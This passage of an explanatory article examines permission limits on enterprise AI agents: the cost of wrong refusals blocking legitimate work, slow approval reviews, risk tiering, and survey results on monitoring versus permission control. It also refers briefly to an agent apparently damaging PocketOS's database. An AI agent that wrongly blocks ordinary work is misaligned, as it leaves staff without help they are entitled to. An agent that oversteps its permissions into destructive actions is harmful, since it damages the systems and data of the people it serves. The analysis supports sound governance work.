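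How much of an agent's benefit a limit removes depends largely on how long each wrong refusal takes to handle. Suppose the agent saves the support employee five minutes on each of 40 complaints a day, or 200 minutes in total. At Noyan's rate of 23%, the limit would wrongly block about nine of them. She would lose 90 minutes, nearly half the benefit, if each exception took 10 minutes of her time, but only nine minutes if each took one.

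If wrong refusals fell to 10% but each exception still took 10 minutes, she would lose 40 minutes. In this example, faster exceptions help more than better predictions. Nine requests a day are also few enough to read properly, unlike 200. But some refusals will be correct, so whoever grants exceptions needs to see the task and why the system blocked the action.

Approval reviews can cause delays before an agent does any work. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing, held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still put work that takes days through reviews designed for six-month projects. A two-week experiment that waits a month for approval takes about three times as long, and some teams stop asking. The interviews support the worry that strict rules lead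 people to hide their AI use, though they don't show how often this happens.

The Brazilian bank Bradesco sets each project's risk level and controls based on whether it involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. A company could use a similar scheme to let low-risk projects skip the long review.

AWS also advises companies to start agents with human approval and give them more freedom once they prove reliable. This works well against ordinary mistakes but less well against attacks, because an agent that has handled 1,000 honest complaints correctly may never have seen a malicious one.

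Limits on agents also need upkeep. Training Noyan's small model took only about 14 minutes on one graphics chip, but somebody has to label examples and update the rules when departments change how they work. When Noyan removed the exemptions for departments that legitimately need a forbidden pair of permissions, another five of the 100 tasks failed. Outdated exemptions would cause the same kind of failure.

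*How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed 21 proposed systems for managing agents' permissions. None fully met all three of its criteria: little effort for users, formally precise rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on AI.

### Why permission control ranks low

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, nearly 79% of respondents said context-aware controls, which take account of the situation an agent is acting in, were important or very important. But only 19% were prioritising permission control, compared with 29% for risk management and 28% for monitoring.

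The three shares add up to 76%, which suggests that each respondent could name only one priority. If so, a security chief who ranked permission control a close second would count the same as one who thought it useless, and the two results wouldn't conflict. Some respondents may also have thought they had already limited their agents enough, since 66% reported clear guardrails defining what their agents may do. They may be wrong, as many respondents in EMA's survey seem to have been.

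Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a survey in which the alliance asked 228 professionals which capabilities would help them use more agents safely. Real-time visibility came first at 52%, followed by separate identities for agents at 45%. Short-lived access for each task got 32%. Respondents could choose several capabilities, so the low ranking isn't only a result of how the alliance asked the question.

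This is probably partly because monitoring is easier to introduce. It doesn't block anyone's work, so no department complains, and a company can switch it on without deciding what each task needs. It is also a sensible place to start, since a company has to know what its agents do before it can write a good allow-list, but monitoring alone wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database.
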